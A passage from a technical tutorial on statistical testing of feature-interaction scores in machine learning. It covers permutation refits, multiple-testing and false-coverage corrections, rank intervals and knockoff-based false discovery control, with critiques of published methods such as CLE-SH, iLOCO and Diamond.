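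The proof for BY shows where $c_m$ comes from. Take one true null pair and run BH. The pair's p-value falls between $(r-1)\alpha/m$ and $r\alpha/m$ with probability $\alpha/m$. With a p-value in that band, the pair gets onto the list only if the list has at least $r$ entries, so it makes up at most $1/r$ of the list. Its average share of the list is therefore at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{m}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right)=\frac{\alpha\,c_m}{m}.$$

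Summing this over at most $m$ null pairs bounds the FDR by $\alpha c_m$, so running the procedure at $\alpha/c_m$ bounds it by $\alpha$. The argument doesn't use the other pairs' p-values, so dependence among the p-values doesn't matter.

The resulting test is conservative. In simulations by Gao and Sun with a nominal FDR of 5%, the actual rate stayed below 0.7%, and they attribute most of the gap to the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) correction.

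Some analysts instead count correlated tests as fewer tests. *Systematic identification of interaction effects between genome- and environment-wide associations*, a diabetes study, tested 18 genetic variants against 5 environmental factors. It counted the 90 pairs as 78.1 effective tests, which barely changed the Bonferroni threshold.

### Refitting to data without interactions

Each correction assumes that the individual p-values are valid, and for most interaction scores no formula provides them. They can come instead from the method in the section on targets, which refits the model to artificial data without interactions. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu give these steps:

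1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the original data. With trees, it is enough to allow each tree only two leaves, so that no tree can combine two features.
2. Calculate the residuals $y_i-F_A(x_i)$, shuffle them among the rows and add them back to the additive predictions. If $\pi(i)$ is the row whose residual goes to row $i$, the new outcome is
$$\tilde y_i=F_A(x_i)+\big(y_{\pi(i)}-F_A(x_{\pi(i)})\big).$$
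3. Train the flexible model on the new outcomes, with the same settings as the original, and compute all the interaction scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.

For a yes-or-no outcome, step 2 draws new outcomes from the additive model's probabilities.

If $b$ of the $B$ refits give a pair at least as high a score as the original model did, its p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value count the original dataset, which under the null hypothesis is one more dataset without interactions. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave them out and return p-values of exactly zero. If an analyst leaves out the ones and uses 100 refits, each true null pair has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher on the original data than in every refit. About 12 of 1,225 null pairs would then get a p-value of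 zero, and they would pass any multiple-testing correction.

The refit p-values are approximate even with the right formula. The additive model must be close to the true main effects, and the residuals must have about the same variance in every row. Otherwise, shuffling the residuals will produce unrealistic data.

The artificial data also contain no interactions at all, which is a stronger hypothesis than the absence of one particular interaction. Suppose features 1 and 2 interact and feature 3 is a near copy of feature 1. The original model may assign some of that interaction to the pair (2,3), but the refits can't, because the interaction is absent from the artificial data. The pair (2,3) then gets a small p-value, although feature 3 has no interaction of its own.

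### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling the outcomes themselves is simpler and needs no additive model, but it removes every connection between the features and the outcome, not just the interaction.

| What the analyst shuffles | What is lost besides the pair's interaction |
|---|---|
| The outcomes | All main effects and all other interactions |
| One feature's values | That feature's main effect, its other interactions and its correlations with other features |
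| The residuals, used alone as outcomes | All main effects and all other interactions |
| The residuals, added back to the additive fit | All other interactions |

Losing the main effects matters because flexible models can turn them into spurious interactions. For example, the three-leaf tree in the section on targets gave two additive features a discrete derivative of 2 instead of 0. If the analyst shuffles the outcomes of 10,000 such rows, the refitted trees fit only noise and their discrete derivatives are typically a few hundredths, so the original value of 2 looks highly significant. If the analyst instead adds shuffled residuals to a good additive fit, the refitted trees produce the same spurious interaction as the original, and a value of 2 looks ordinary.

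Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, compared three permutation tests for interactions in neural networks. They simulated a trait influenced by ten genes, with interactions in six of the 45 gene pairs, and scored each pair with a Shapley-based index. When they shuffled the outcomes, or used shuffled residuals alone, most of the non-interacting pairs came out as significant. When they added the shuffled residuals to the predictions of a main-effects network, the test correctly found most of those pairs not significant. In separate simulations without interactions, this third test's false positive rate matched the nominal rate.

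Those simulations without interactions had linear main effects, which suit the main-effects network, so they don't show how the test behaves when that network fits the main effects badly. The section on synthetic control features describes another study in which permutation tests failed.

Shuffling residuals is less risky in linear regression than in neural networks. *Interaction Testing* reports that tests based on shuffled outcomes may not be even approximately valid, and proposes shuffling the null model's residuals instead. Cui and colleagues explain that leaving out the main effects does no harm in a linear model because it estimates main effects and interactions as separate terms. A neural network learns both through the same hidden units, so removing one changes how it learns the other.

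### How many refits a small p-value takes

With $B$ refits, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. To keep $k$ of $m$ pairs, BH needs p-values of at most $k\alpha/m$, so

$$B\ge\frac{m}{k\alpha}-1.$$

BY multiplies the fraction by $c_m$. Keeping three of 1,225 pairs at the 0.05 level takes about 8,200 refits under BH and 63,000 under BY. Bonferroni needs about 24,500, regardless of how many pairs the analyst hopes to keep. At Gao and Sun's seven seconds per refit, BH would take 16 hours on one graphics processor and BY would take five days.

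These are minimums, because with 8,200 refits each of the three pairs has to score higher than all of its refits. If a single refit scores higher than the weakest pair, that pair's p-value doubles and the three pairs no longer pass the correction together.

Far fewer refits are common. Gao and Sun combined 100 refits with BY in 440 simulated runs and never kept a pair. With 1,225 pairs, this was certain in advance because the smallest possible p-value was 0.0099 and the most lenient BY threshold was 0.0065. Even with BH, they could have kept pairs only if at least 243 had scored higher than in all their refits.

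One shortcut is to calculate the mean and standard deviation of a pair's scores across the refits and compute the p-value from a normal distribution. This can produce tiny p-values from 100 refits, but they depend on the far tail of the distribution, and 100 refits are too few to check whether the scores follow it there. Gao and Sun tried this with $H^2$ and got many false positives (see the section on replication).

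A safer way to save refits is to compare each pair's score with the highest score that *any* pair reaches in each refit. If a pair beats that maximum in at least 95% of the refits, chance alone would rarely give any pair in the family such a high score. The comparison already corrects for the number of pairs, so the p-value only has to reach 0.05, and 19 refits are enough in principle. Cui and colleagues used 50 in their simulations. However, the scores must be comparable across pairs. With $H^2$, a pair of irrelevant features can score close to 1 by chance in any refit, which would raise the maximum and hide real interactions.

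If each pair has a p-value from a formula, the analyst can use the smallest p-value in each simulated dataset instead of the highest score. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, a breast cancer study, did this for 72 interactions, simulating 10,000 datasets from regressions with main effects only and recording the smallest of the 72 p-values each time. An interaction's adjusted p-value was the share of these minimums below its own p-value. Refitting the model that many times is practical for a regression but not for most neural networks.

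A search that covers several interaction orders can use one null distribution for all orders or a separate one for each. Motsinger-Reif (2008) compares these options in *The effect of alternative permutation testing strategies*. With 50 features there are 16 times as many triples as pairs, so under a single distribution most of the maximums may come from triples, making the test too strict for pairs. Separate distributions make pairs easier to detect, but allowing a 5% error rate for each order could give a 10% error rate over pairs and triples together.

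The analyst can estimate the false discovery rate (FDR) by counting pairs, without calculating p-values. If 20 pairs score above some cutoff in the original model, and an average of 2 do in the refits, the estimated FDR is 10%. Cui and colleagues chose their cutoffs this way when they analysed real data. This method needs far fewer refits than BH, but it gives an estimate of the FDR rather than a proven limit.

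### Explained rows are not repeated training

Analysts can compute p-values with much less computation by using the rows they explain. One model and 2,000 rows give 2,000 scores for each feature pair, and a t-test on them can produce an extremely small p-value. Like the fixed-model intervals in the previous section, this test applies only to that one model.

Suppose a pair's interaction score averages zero over refits, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between models. In the analyst's model, the score averages 0.02 over 2000 rows, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between rows. The t-test uses a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{2000}=0.0022$ and gives a p-value below $10^{-18}$. Using the standard deviation between models instead gives a p-value of about 0.5.

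No correction can repair this. If all 1,225 pairs behaved like this one, about 930 would pass Bonferroni.

The software package CLE-SH tests across rows in this way. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) present it as a way to make SHAP analysis statistically valid. It takes a table of features and their SHAP values and reports the significant patterns. For each important feature, it picks one partner feature with a quick rule from the SHAP library, then tests whether the first feature's SHAP values depend on the partner, using a significance threshold of 0.05.

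In the published examples, the SHAP values come from five models, each trained on 80% of the data and applied to the rest. The tests pool these values and treat them as independent observations, although they come from only five training runs on heavily overlapping data. For a continuous feature, the package fits one curve to the rows with low partner values and another to the rows with high partner values, then compares the two curves at every observed feature value with a paired test. A sigmoid curve has only four fitted parameters, so a thousand points along it are not independent observations.

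The package also chooses the partners on the same rows that it uses for the tests. In one example, on inflammatory bowel disease, the package selects 12 of 283 features as important. About 3,300 pairs contain at least one of those 12 features, but the package tests at most 12 of these pairs. Kim and colleagues describe no correction for either the number of pairs tested or the number of candidate pairs.

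The CLE-SH paper presents the method as a tool for early exploration and warns that large datasets can make negligible effects statistically significant. The output is reasonable to use as a list of feature pairs to test on other data, but its p-values shouldn't appear in a paper as evidence that an interaction would recur.

### Testing fewer candidates

A smaller family raises the thresholds and requires fewer refits, but the analyst has to shrink it without using the noise in the scores under test. Suppose none of 1,225 pairs interacts, and an analyst picks the 20 with the smallest p-values and applies BH as if they were the only candidates. The largest of the 20 p-values will be about 0.016, which is below the BH threshold of 0.05 at rank 20, so all 20 false pairs pass.

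The simplest remedy is to rank all 1,225 pairs on one part of the data and test the top 20 on the other. The second part played no role in the choice, so the correction only has to cover 20 candidates. Keeping three pairs then takes at least 133 refits under BH and 479 under BY, instead of 8,200 and 63,000. The ranking doesn't need valid p-values, because a poor ranking reduces power but doesn't create false discoveries.

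Splitting the data leaves fewer rows in each part, so weak interactions become harder to find. Lau, Kress and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient gene–environment interaction testing through bootstrap aggregating*, address this loss in a related problem, where the analyst first builds a genetic risk score and then tests its interaction with the environment. They train many models on bootstrap resamples and score each person using only the models trained without that person. This lets the analyst use the full dataset for both steps.

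*Hierarchical testing* starts with a broad test and runs narrower ones only where the broad test is positive. Friedman and Popescu start with a version of $H^2$ that measures whether a feature interacts with any other. They then look for the partners of the features that do, and look for three-way interactions only where a feature has several partners. They tried this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, where features 1, 2 and 3 had a three-way interaction and features 4 and 5 had a pairwise one. The first step identified features 1 to 5, and the later steps recovered both interactions.

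Friedman and Popescu's hierarchical search narrows 100 features to five, which reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to ten. Under Bonferroni, the minimum number of refits falls from about 99,000 to 199. They used only ten refits, though, and judged the scores by eye against their spread under the null hypothesis. They also used the same data at every step. A chance interaction between two features helps both pass the first step, so a formal test that counts only the surviving pairs needs fresh data for the second. A hierarchy can also miss a real interaction, because a feature with a single weak interaction may fail the first step, and the analyst will then never test the pair.

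Another option is to test only pairs in which one or both features have a main effect. If 8 of 50 features have a main effect, requiring both leaves 28 pairs to test, and requiring at least one leaves 364. Either rule excludes some real interactions. For example, when two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither has a main effect, yet their interaction explains all the variation in the outcome.

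Cui and colleagues used this approach on cholesterol data from 424,389 people in UK Biobank. They started with 65 genes that earlier studies had linked to related traits, which left 2,080 pairs to test for each of three cholesterol measures. They argue that choosing genes by their main effects doesn't bias the interaction test, because the artificial datasets keep those main effects. The argument depends on how well the main-effects network captures these effects, especially since strong main effects are the most likely source of spurious interactions.

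They found 19 interactions at an estimated FDR of 10%. Nine of these had p-values below 0.05 in a separate sample of 4,620 Finns, compared with about one expected by chance. The Finnish sample was too small to show that the other ten are false.

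## Estimated sizes and ranks after picking the top interactions

A multiple-testing correction determines which interactions are selected but does not adjust their estimated sizes, which are usually too large.

### Why the strongest score is too high

An estimate that is unbiased for a pair of features chosen in advance is biased upwards when the analyst picks the pair for its high score. Each estimate is the true score plus an error, so a pair with a positive error is more likely to rank first. Suppose two pairs both have a true score of 0.20, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.05. Each estimate averages 0.20, but the higher of the two averages 0.228.

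The bias grows with the number of candidates. If none of 1,225 pairs interacts and the errors in their scores are independent and normal, the highest score averages about 3.3 standard errors above zero. If the analyst ranks by absolute value, so that strong redundancy counts as much as strong synergy, the average is 3.5. Both averages are lower when the errors tend to rise and fall together.

Real interactions are overestimated too. If the true scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors, a pair's true score is on average half its estimate. Someone who plans a follow-up study around the published score will then need about four times as many rows as they expected.

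Ranking also favours the least precisely measured pairs. If half of the 1,225 null pairs have a standard error of 0.01 and the other half have 0.03, the top pair will almost always come from the noisier half.

### Why ordinary intervals fail after selection

If an analyst computes 95% intervals for all 1,225 null pairs, about 61 of the intervals will miss the true value of zero. If the analyst publishes only the ten strongest pairs, all ten of their intervals will almost certainly be among those 61.

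The ordinary 95% interval for the top pair misses the true score less often when there are real interactions. But if the true scores are as spread out as the estimation errors, the interval still contains the true score only about 30% of the time.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, propose controlling the *false coverage rate* (FCR) instead. If $R$ is the number of intervals the analyst reports and $V$ is the number of those that miss their targets, then

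$$\text{FCR}=E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

To keep the FCR at or below $q$ after selecting $R$ of $m$ candidates, the analyst builds each interval at level $1-Rq/m$ instead of $1-q$. For ten of 1,225 pairs and $q=0.05$, the level is 1 − 10 × 0.05/1,225, or about 99.96%.

| Pairs selected from 1,225 | Level of each interval | Half-width in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 4.1 |
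| 10 | 99.96% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 2.9 |
| 1,225 | 95% | 1.96 |

The reasoning resembles the proof for the Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) test in the previous section. An interval at this level misses the true value with probability $Rq/m$, and each miss makes up $1/R$ of the list, so each candidate contributes about $q/m$ to the FCR, and all $m$ together contribute $q$. This is only a sketch, because $R$ depends on the data.

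The null example confirms the result. On average, 0.5 of the 1,225 pairs have estimates more than 3.5 standard errors from zero. If the analyst selects the ten pairs with the largest absolute estimates, an average of 0.5 of their ten intervals, or 5%, miss the true value of zero.

Benjamini and Yekutieli prove FCR control for one-sided intervals, and for a modified version of two-sided intervals, when the scores have the same kind of positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure requires. To allow for any dependence, the analyst can divide $q$ by the factor $c_m$ from the BY test. If the analyst selects ten of 1,225 pairs, this increases each interval's half-width from 3.5 to 4.0 standard errors.

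If BH and the adjusted intervals use the same two-sided p-values and error rate, every pair that BH keeps has an adjusted interval that excludes zero, except for exact ties with the threshold. Benjamini and Yekutieli use this to prove that BH also limits errors of direction, such as reporting synergy where the features are redundant.

The FCR is an average over the list, and the misses are concentrated among the highest-ranked pairs. In the null example, the adjusted interval for the strongest pair misses zero 39% of the time, although the rate across all ten is 5%. An analyst who mainly reports the top pair needs *simultaneous* intervals, which all contain their targets at once with 95% probability. A Bonferroni correction over all 1,225 pairs gives these intervals a half-width of 4.1 standard errors. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that simultaneous coverage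 guarantees coverage after selection at the same level or better, but the reverse does not hold.

### Forty pairs of cocktail ingredients

The selection rule matters in a published example from *iLOCO*. The paper applied the minipatch version of its score to 15,972 cocktail recipes, with the 200 most common ingredients as features and the official rating on a cocktail website as the outcome. Its results figure shows 40 of the 19,900 ingredient pairs, each with a 90% interval, and the paper treats intervals that exclude zero as statistically significant.

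*iLOCO* gives no rule for choosing the 40 pairs. It describes the intervals as marginal, meaning that each is valid on its own, and says that they control the false coverage rate (FCR). Its algorithm uses the ordinary half-width of 1.645 standard errors, with no adjustment for selection. Marginal intervals control the FCR if the analyst reports all of them or chooses which to report without looking at the data, but not if the 40 are the highest-scoring pairs.

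In that case, each interval should have a level of 1 − 40 × 0.1/19,900, or 99.98%, and a half-width of 3.7 standard errors. The published intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. A reader can apply the adjustment to the figure by checking whether a score is at least 2.3 times the half-width of its published interval.

The highlighted pairs include triple sec with agave syrup, and coffee liqueur with espresso. Both are familiar combinations, which makes the interactions plausible but doesn't correct any bias in their estimated sizes from picking the top scores. Cranberry juice with black raspberry liqueur has a fairly high score and a wide interval. *iLOCO* suggests that drinkers may disagree about the combination, but noisy scores are also the most likely to reach the top of a list by chance.

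The other figure in *iLOCO* shows all 105 pairs of the fifteen yes-or-no columns in the car data. Because no pairs were selected beforehand, the marginal intervals are appropriate for the figure as a whole. But a reader who then looks only at the intervals that exclude zero is selecting pairs. With valid 90% intervals and no interactions, about ten of the 105 would exclude zero by chance.

### Conditioning on the selection

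*Selective inference* corrects for a choice by calculating probabilities only over the repetitions in which the analyst would make the same choice. Suppose an analyst reports a pair only if its score is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and one pair scores 2.5. A null pair scores that high 0.6% of the time. But among null pairs that pass the cutoff, 25% score at least 2.5, so the selective p-value is 0.25. A score of 4 would have a selective p-value of about 0.001.

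Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling*, apply this idea to an earlier choice in the analysis. Their analyst is "reluctant" in the sense of adding an interaction only if an additive model is not enough. The method has two steps:

1. Fit a sparse additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and drops the features that contribute little. The fitting procedure includes a small amount of random noise that the analyst generates.
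2. For each pair with at least one feature in the model, add the product of the two features to a regression on the selected curves. Calculate a p-value for the product's coefficient, conditional on the features and other details of the fit in step 1.

The data used to test interactions in step 2 also determined which features the additive model contains. An ordinary test doesn't account for this, which can make the p-values for interactions too small. The added noise makes the conditional distribution easier to calculate and keeps the selection from using up all the information in the data. At the setting Huang and colleagues chose, the selection is about as accurate as one based on 90% of the rows, while the test still uses all the rows.

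Simulations with 200 rows and 20 features compared the new method with the ordinary ("naive") test and with data splitting. The naive test was invalid in most settings, especially with noisy outcomes or correlated features. When the two groups of features were uncorrelated with each other, the naive test was valid and recovered the interactions better than the new method. Intervals from the new method were only slightly wider than naive ones and much narrower than those from splitting.

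The comparison puts splitting at a disadvantage because 90% of the rows went to selecting the main effects. That left only 20 rows for testing, sometimes too few to fit the regression. In a separate example, Huang and colleagues varied the share of data used for selection. The new method gave shorter intervals than splitting at every share tested, but the advantage was smaller when splitting kept more rows for testing.

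They also tested the method on 7,358 flights from New York's JFK airport in January 2024, with 16 features and arrival delay as the outcome. They ran the analysis on a random tenth of the flights and checked each significant interaction on the rest. The naive test found ten interactions, four of which were also significant in the remaining flights. The new method found 13, eight of which were confirmed this way. Over 500 such subsamples, the new method had a higher average share of confirmed interactions and found more of those present in the remaining flights. This comparison did not include data splitting.

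The flight results favour the new method, but the 500 subsamples all come from the same month of flights, so they show how the methods respond to resampling, not how well the interactions would replicate in another month. The two methods were also scored against different sets of true interactions, because each tested pairs built on its own additive model. In the single analysis, the published rates imply that the naive test had 32 interactions to find and the new method had 26.

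The method corrects for choosing the main effects, but not for picking the strongest pairs afterwards. Huang and colleagues kept every pair with a p-value below 0.1, and 16 features make 120 pairs, so up to 12 could pass by chance. An analyst who wants a short list still has to apply BH or BY to the p-values and adjust the intervals. The method also assumes normal errors and interactions that are products of features, so it doesn't provide intervals for Shapley interactions in a neural network.

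### Intervals for ranks

Readers often remember an interaction's rank rather than its score, and a rank is also an estimate. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) show in *Confident Feature Ranking* how unstable the ranks of single features can be. They explained one model of bike rentals using repeated samples of 50 rows. The features "working day" and "month" appeared in one order in 69% of the samples and in the other order in 29%.

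Their method builds simultaneous confidence intervals for all the ranks. It compares every pair of features with a paired t-test on their row-by-row scores, then adjusts the p-values with Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. Each feature's rank interval comes from counting how many others are significantly stronger or weaker. For example, if one of 36 features is significantly weaker than two others and significantly stronger than 20, its rank interval is 3 to 16.

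A rank interval can miss the true rank only if at least one pairwise comparison is wrong, and Holm's method limits the probability of that to 5%. The intervals therefore remain valid whichever ranks the analyst highlights. They also give a top-$k$ set, which is every candidate whose interval includes rank $k$ or better. This set contains the true top $k$ with at least 95% probability but may have more than $k$ members.

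Bootstrapping the ranks directly is simpler, but in simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, the resulting intervals contained all the true ranks less often than they should. Neuhof and Benjamini's own intervals had coverage near 100% when the target was 90%, though coverage can still fall short when the row scores have very long tails.

These intervals normally treat the model as fixed, but in one example Neuhof and Benjamini trained 10 or 40 models on resampled data and used each model's scores as one observation. The rank intervals were narrower with 40 models, though this may be partly an error, because the t-test doesn't correct for overlap between the training sets.

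### Testing whether the top of the list is stable

An analyst may need to know only whether the first few places are right. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test this by conditioning on the observed ranking, another form of selective inference. To confirm the top feature, the test must reject, for every other feature, the hypothesis that that feature is at least as important as the top one. If the runner-up is the hardest to rule out, the gap between first and second place must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference at the 0.05 level.

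The threshold doesn't rise with the number of candidates, because a feature must win every comparison to be called the most important. Extra competitors therefore don't make a false claim more likely to pass by luck. To confirm an order, the analyst tests the first-place feature against all the others, then the second-place feature against everything below it, and so on until a test fails. To confirm a top-$k$ set, the analyst checks that each member beats every feature outside the set.

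Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to SHAP scores whose only error came from sampling coalitions. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the 30 applicants at the 0.05 level. The test still tended to confirm more ranks than a method based on Holm's correction. Across five datasets, its error rate never exceeded the nominal level.

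More computation can resolve this kind of instability. If two scores differ by $d$ and their sampled terms have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the number of samples needed for each is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

Distinguishing scores of 0.30 and 0.20 with an ordinary test, when both have a standard deviation of 4, takes about 12,300 samples each. The analyst can't keep adding samples and retesting until the test passes, because every new test is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer one algorithm with a stricter test that allows repeated testing, and another that discards the old samples for the two features and draws new ones.

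### From single features to pairs

Both rank methods were developed and tested on single features. The method of Neuhof and Benjamini needs only a table of scores with one row per observation, so the columns can also be pairs of features. Ranking 50 features takes 2,450 one-sided comparisons, and ranking their 1,225 pairs takes about 1.5 million. The strictest threshold rises from 4.1 to 5.4 standard errors of the difference, so detecting the same gap takes about 1.7 times as many rows.

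The larger problem is that many pairs may have almost the same score. Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked 118 features. Of these, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and each got an interval covering all 31 bottom ranks. If only ten of 1,225 pairs interact and the rest are tied at zero, the other 1,215 share the ranks from 11 to 1,225, and no amount of data will separate them. Noise also raises averages of absolute scores, so rank intervals built on those averages may, with high confidence, place a noisy pair above one with a stronger interaction.

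The test by Goldwasser and Hooker assumes that the errors of different scores are independent. Pair scores from a single sample of coalitions violate this assumption because their errors offset each other. When two errors tend to have opposite signs, the difference between the scores varies more than the test allows for, so the test may confirm an order too easily. Goldwasser and Hooker found no excess errors with KernelSHAP, which also uses one sample for all its scores, but they tested only single features. An analyst can draw a separate sample of coalitions for each leading pair to make the errors independent, or use the paired comparisons of Neuhof and Benjamini, which don't require independence.

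## Controlling false discoveries with synthetic control features

Most of the corrections described so far need a valid p-value for every candidate, and computing these can take thousands of refits for a flexible model. Knockoffs avoid p-values. The analyst adds a synthetic copy of each feature that has no connection of its own to the outcome, trains one model on the originals and the copies together, and counts how often the copies look important. This method comes with a proof that it controls the false discovery rate (FDR) for single features, but its best-known extension to pairs has no such proof.

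### Knockoffs for single features

Knockoffs $\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_n$ of the features $X_1,\dots,X_n$ must have two properties:

1. If the analyst swaps any of the features with their own knockoffs, the joint distribution of all $2n$ columns stays the same.
2. Given the original features, the knockoffs carry no further information about the outcome.

The second property is easy to ensure by generating the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. The first is harder, and shuffling each column is not enough. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2019) considers an irrelevant feature $X_2$ that is correlated with a relevant feature $X_1$. The correlation may make $X_2$ look important. A shuffled copy loses the correlation and looks less important, so it is too weak a control. A valid knockoff of $X_2$ has the same correlation with $X_1$ as $X_2$ does.

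If the features are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the analyst can draw the knockoffs from

$$\tilde X\mid X\;\sim\; N\big(X-D\Sigma^{-1}X,\;\;2D-D\Sigma^{-1}D\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The features and knockoffs together then have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma & \Sigma-D\\ \Sigma-D & \Sigma\end{pmatrix}.$$

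Subtracting $D$ changes only the diagonal, so the knockoff of feature $j$ has the same covariance with every other feature as feature $j$ does. Its covariance with feature $j$ is $s_j lower than feature $j$'s variance. A large $s_j$ is better, because a model can't distinguish a feature from a nearly identical knockoff, but the values have to be small enough to leave a valid covariance matrix.

For features with variance 1, one standard choice in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) sets every $s_j$ to 1 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, whichever is smaller. For two features with correlation 0.5, $s_j=1$ and each knockoff is uncorrelated with its original. With correlation 0.9, $s_j=0.2$ and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which makes real effects harder to detect.

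After training, the analyst computes an importance score $Z_j$ for each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. Any importance measure will do if it treats the two alike. *Knockoff-ML*, a method for health records, uses SHAP values. The test statistic is the difference

$$W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j.$$

This statistic is *antisymmetric*, meaning that swapping the feature with its knockoff reverses its sign. For an irrelevant feature, the swap leaves the distribution of the whole dataset unchanged, including the outcome, so $W_j$ is as likely to be −3 as +3. Relevant features tend to have large positive values. The number of features with $W_j\le-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have $W_j\ge t$. To keep the FDR at or below $q$, the analyst finds the smallest $t$ for which

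$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and reports every feature with $W_j\ge t$. If 40 features are at or above $t$ and three are at or below $-t$, the estimated FDR is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%.

The 1 in the numerator prevents very short lists from passing by luck, because a list then needs at least five features to pass at $q=0.2$. Without it, an analyst with no relevant features would report at least one whenever the largest difference was positive, which happens half the time.

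The guarantee holds for any learner and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but it requires knowing the exact distribution of the features. If the analyst has to estimate that distribution, Barber and colleagues show that the FDR can rise in proportion to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the others. Knockoffs also double the number of features in the model, which can reduce power, as *Stability of a Generalized Debiased Lasso with Applications to Resampling-Based Variable Selection* (2024) notes.

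### Why pairs are harder

With 30 features and 30 knockoffs, there are 435 pairs of originals, 870 pairs that combine an original with another feature's knockoff, and 435 pairs of knockoffs. Each original pair has three counterparts that contain a knockoff, so simply subtracting one control score from the original score no longer works.

A more serious problem arises when two features both affect the outcome but don't interact. Reporting them as an interacting pair would be a false discovery, but the swap argument doesn't apply to them, because swapping a relevant feature with its knockoff changes its relationship to the outcome. So the pair's score isn't guaranteed to have the same distribution as its counterparts' scores.

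In practice, scores for non-interacting pairs of real features and scores for pairs containing knockoffs have different distributions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, found that many interaction measures give higher scores to two important features that don't interact than to two random features. Knockoffs have little importance of their own, so pairs containing them score lower than these non-interacting pairs, which then look like discoveries.

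### How Diamond scores pairs

Chen and colleagues published their method, Diamond, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. It grew out of DeepROCK, a method for neural networks that Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) had tested on the same ten simulated functions. Diamond also works with other models, including boosted trees and transformers.

Diamond first generates the knockoffs and trains the model on all $2n$ columns. For neural networks, Diamond and DeepROCK both add an input layer that connects each feature to its own knockoff. The feature and its knockoff start with equal weights and compete during training, which made DeepROCK much better at finding real interactions.

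Diamond then scores every pair except those that join a feature to its own knockoff. For trees, it uses the interaction scores from TreeSHAP, an algorithm for computing Shapley-based scores. For networks, it uses the *Expected Hessian*,

$$e_{ij}=\sum_x \mathbb E\Big[(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\;ab\;\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+ab\,(x-x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an explained row, $x'$ is a random background row, and $a$ and $b$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The second derivative measures how fast the effect of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. It is 1 everywhere for the function $x_ix_j$ and 0 for an additive function. A trained network is never exactly additive, so features without a real interaction still get nonzero scores.

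The next step, which Chen and colleagues call non-additivity distillation, tries to remove the part of each score that comes from the importance of the two features separately. It models the score of a pair as

$$e_{ij}=h_i(Z_i)+h_j(Z_j)+b_{ij}+s_{ij}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the single-feature importance scores, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are curves, and $b_{ij}$ is a bias that depends only on which features are in the pair. Diamond fits the curves and the bias by weighted regression across all pairs and uses the residual as its estimate of the interaction, $s_{ij}$.

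This regression assumes that the two importance scores contribute separately to the pair's score. Suppose that training errors give a score of 1 to any two important features and 0 to every other pair. No sum of two curves can fit this pattern. An unimportant feature must contribute 0, because two of them score 0 together. An important feature must then also contribute 0, because it scores 0 when paired with an unimportant one. The sum for two important features would therefore be 0 instead of 1, so the regression leaves most of the false score in the residual. Knockoffs can't reveal this mistake, because pairs of knockoffs rarely have two high importance scores.

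DeepROCK instead divided the absolute pair score by $\sqrt{|Z_iZ_j|}$, which assumes that false scores grow in proportion to that quantity. Neither assumption follows from the definition of a knockoff.

### The threshold rule

Diamond ranks the residuals and looks for the lowest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{\#\{\text{pairs with at least one knockoff}\}-2\,\#\{\text{pairs of two knockoffs}\}}{\#\{\text{pairs of originals}\}}\le q,$$

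counting only pairs at or above the cutoff. Suppose 40 original pairs pass, along with 10 pairs that contain a knockoff, three of which consist of two knockoffs. The estimated FDR is (10 − 6)/40 = 0.10.

The subtraction comes from a count of two types of false pair:

- *Two irrelevant features.* Each could be an original or a knockoff, so there are four equally likely combinations. For every pair of two knockoffs, the analyst should expect one false original pair and three pairs with at least one knockoff. The three knockoff pairs in the example therefore imply three false original pairs and account for nine of the ten pairs with a knockoff.
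- *One important and one irrelevant feature.* The irrelevant feature is as likely to be a knockoff as an original. The one remaining pair with a knockoff therefore implies one more false original pair.

The total is four false pairs out of 40. DeepROCK divided by the number of passing pairs, including those with knockoffs, which would have given 4/50 = 0.08.

Chen and colleagues say Diamond guarantees FDR control, but their appendix contains no theorem showing this. Diamond borrows the count from a method for detecting linked peptides (short protein fragments), where researchers add deliberately wrong "decoy" sequences to a database and check how often the search matches them. The evidence that the rule controls the FDR for interactions comes from simulations.

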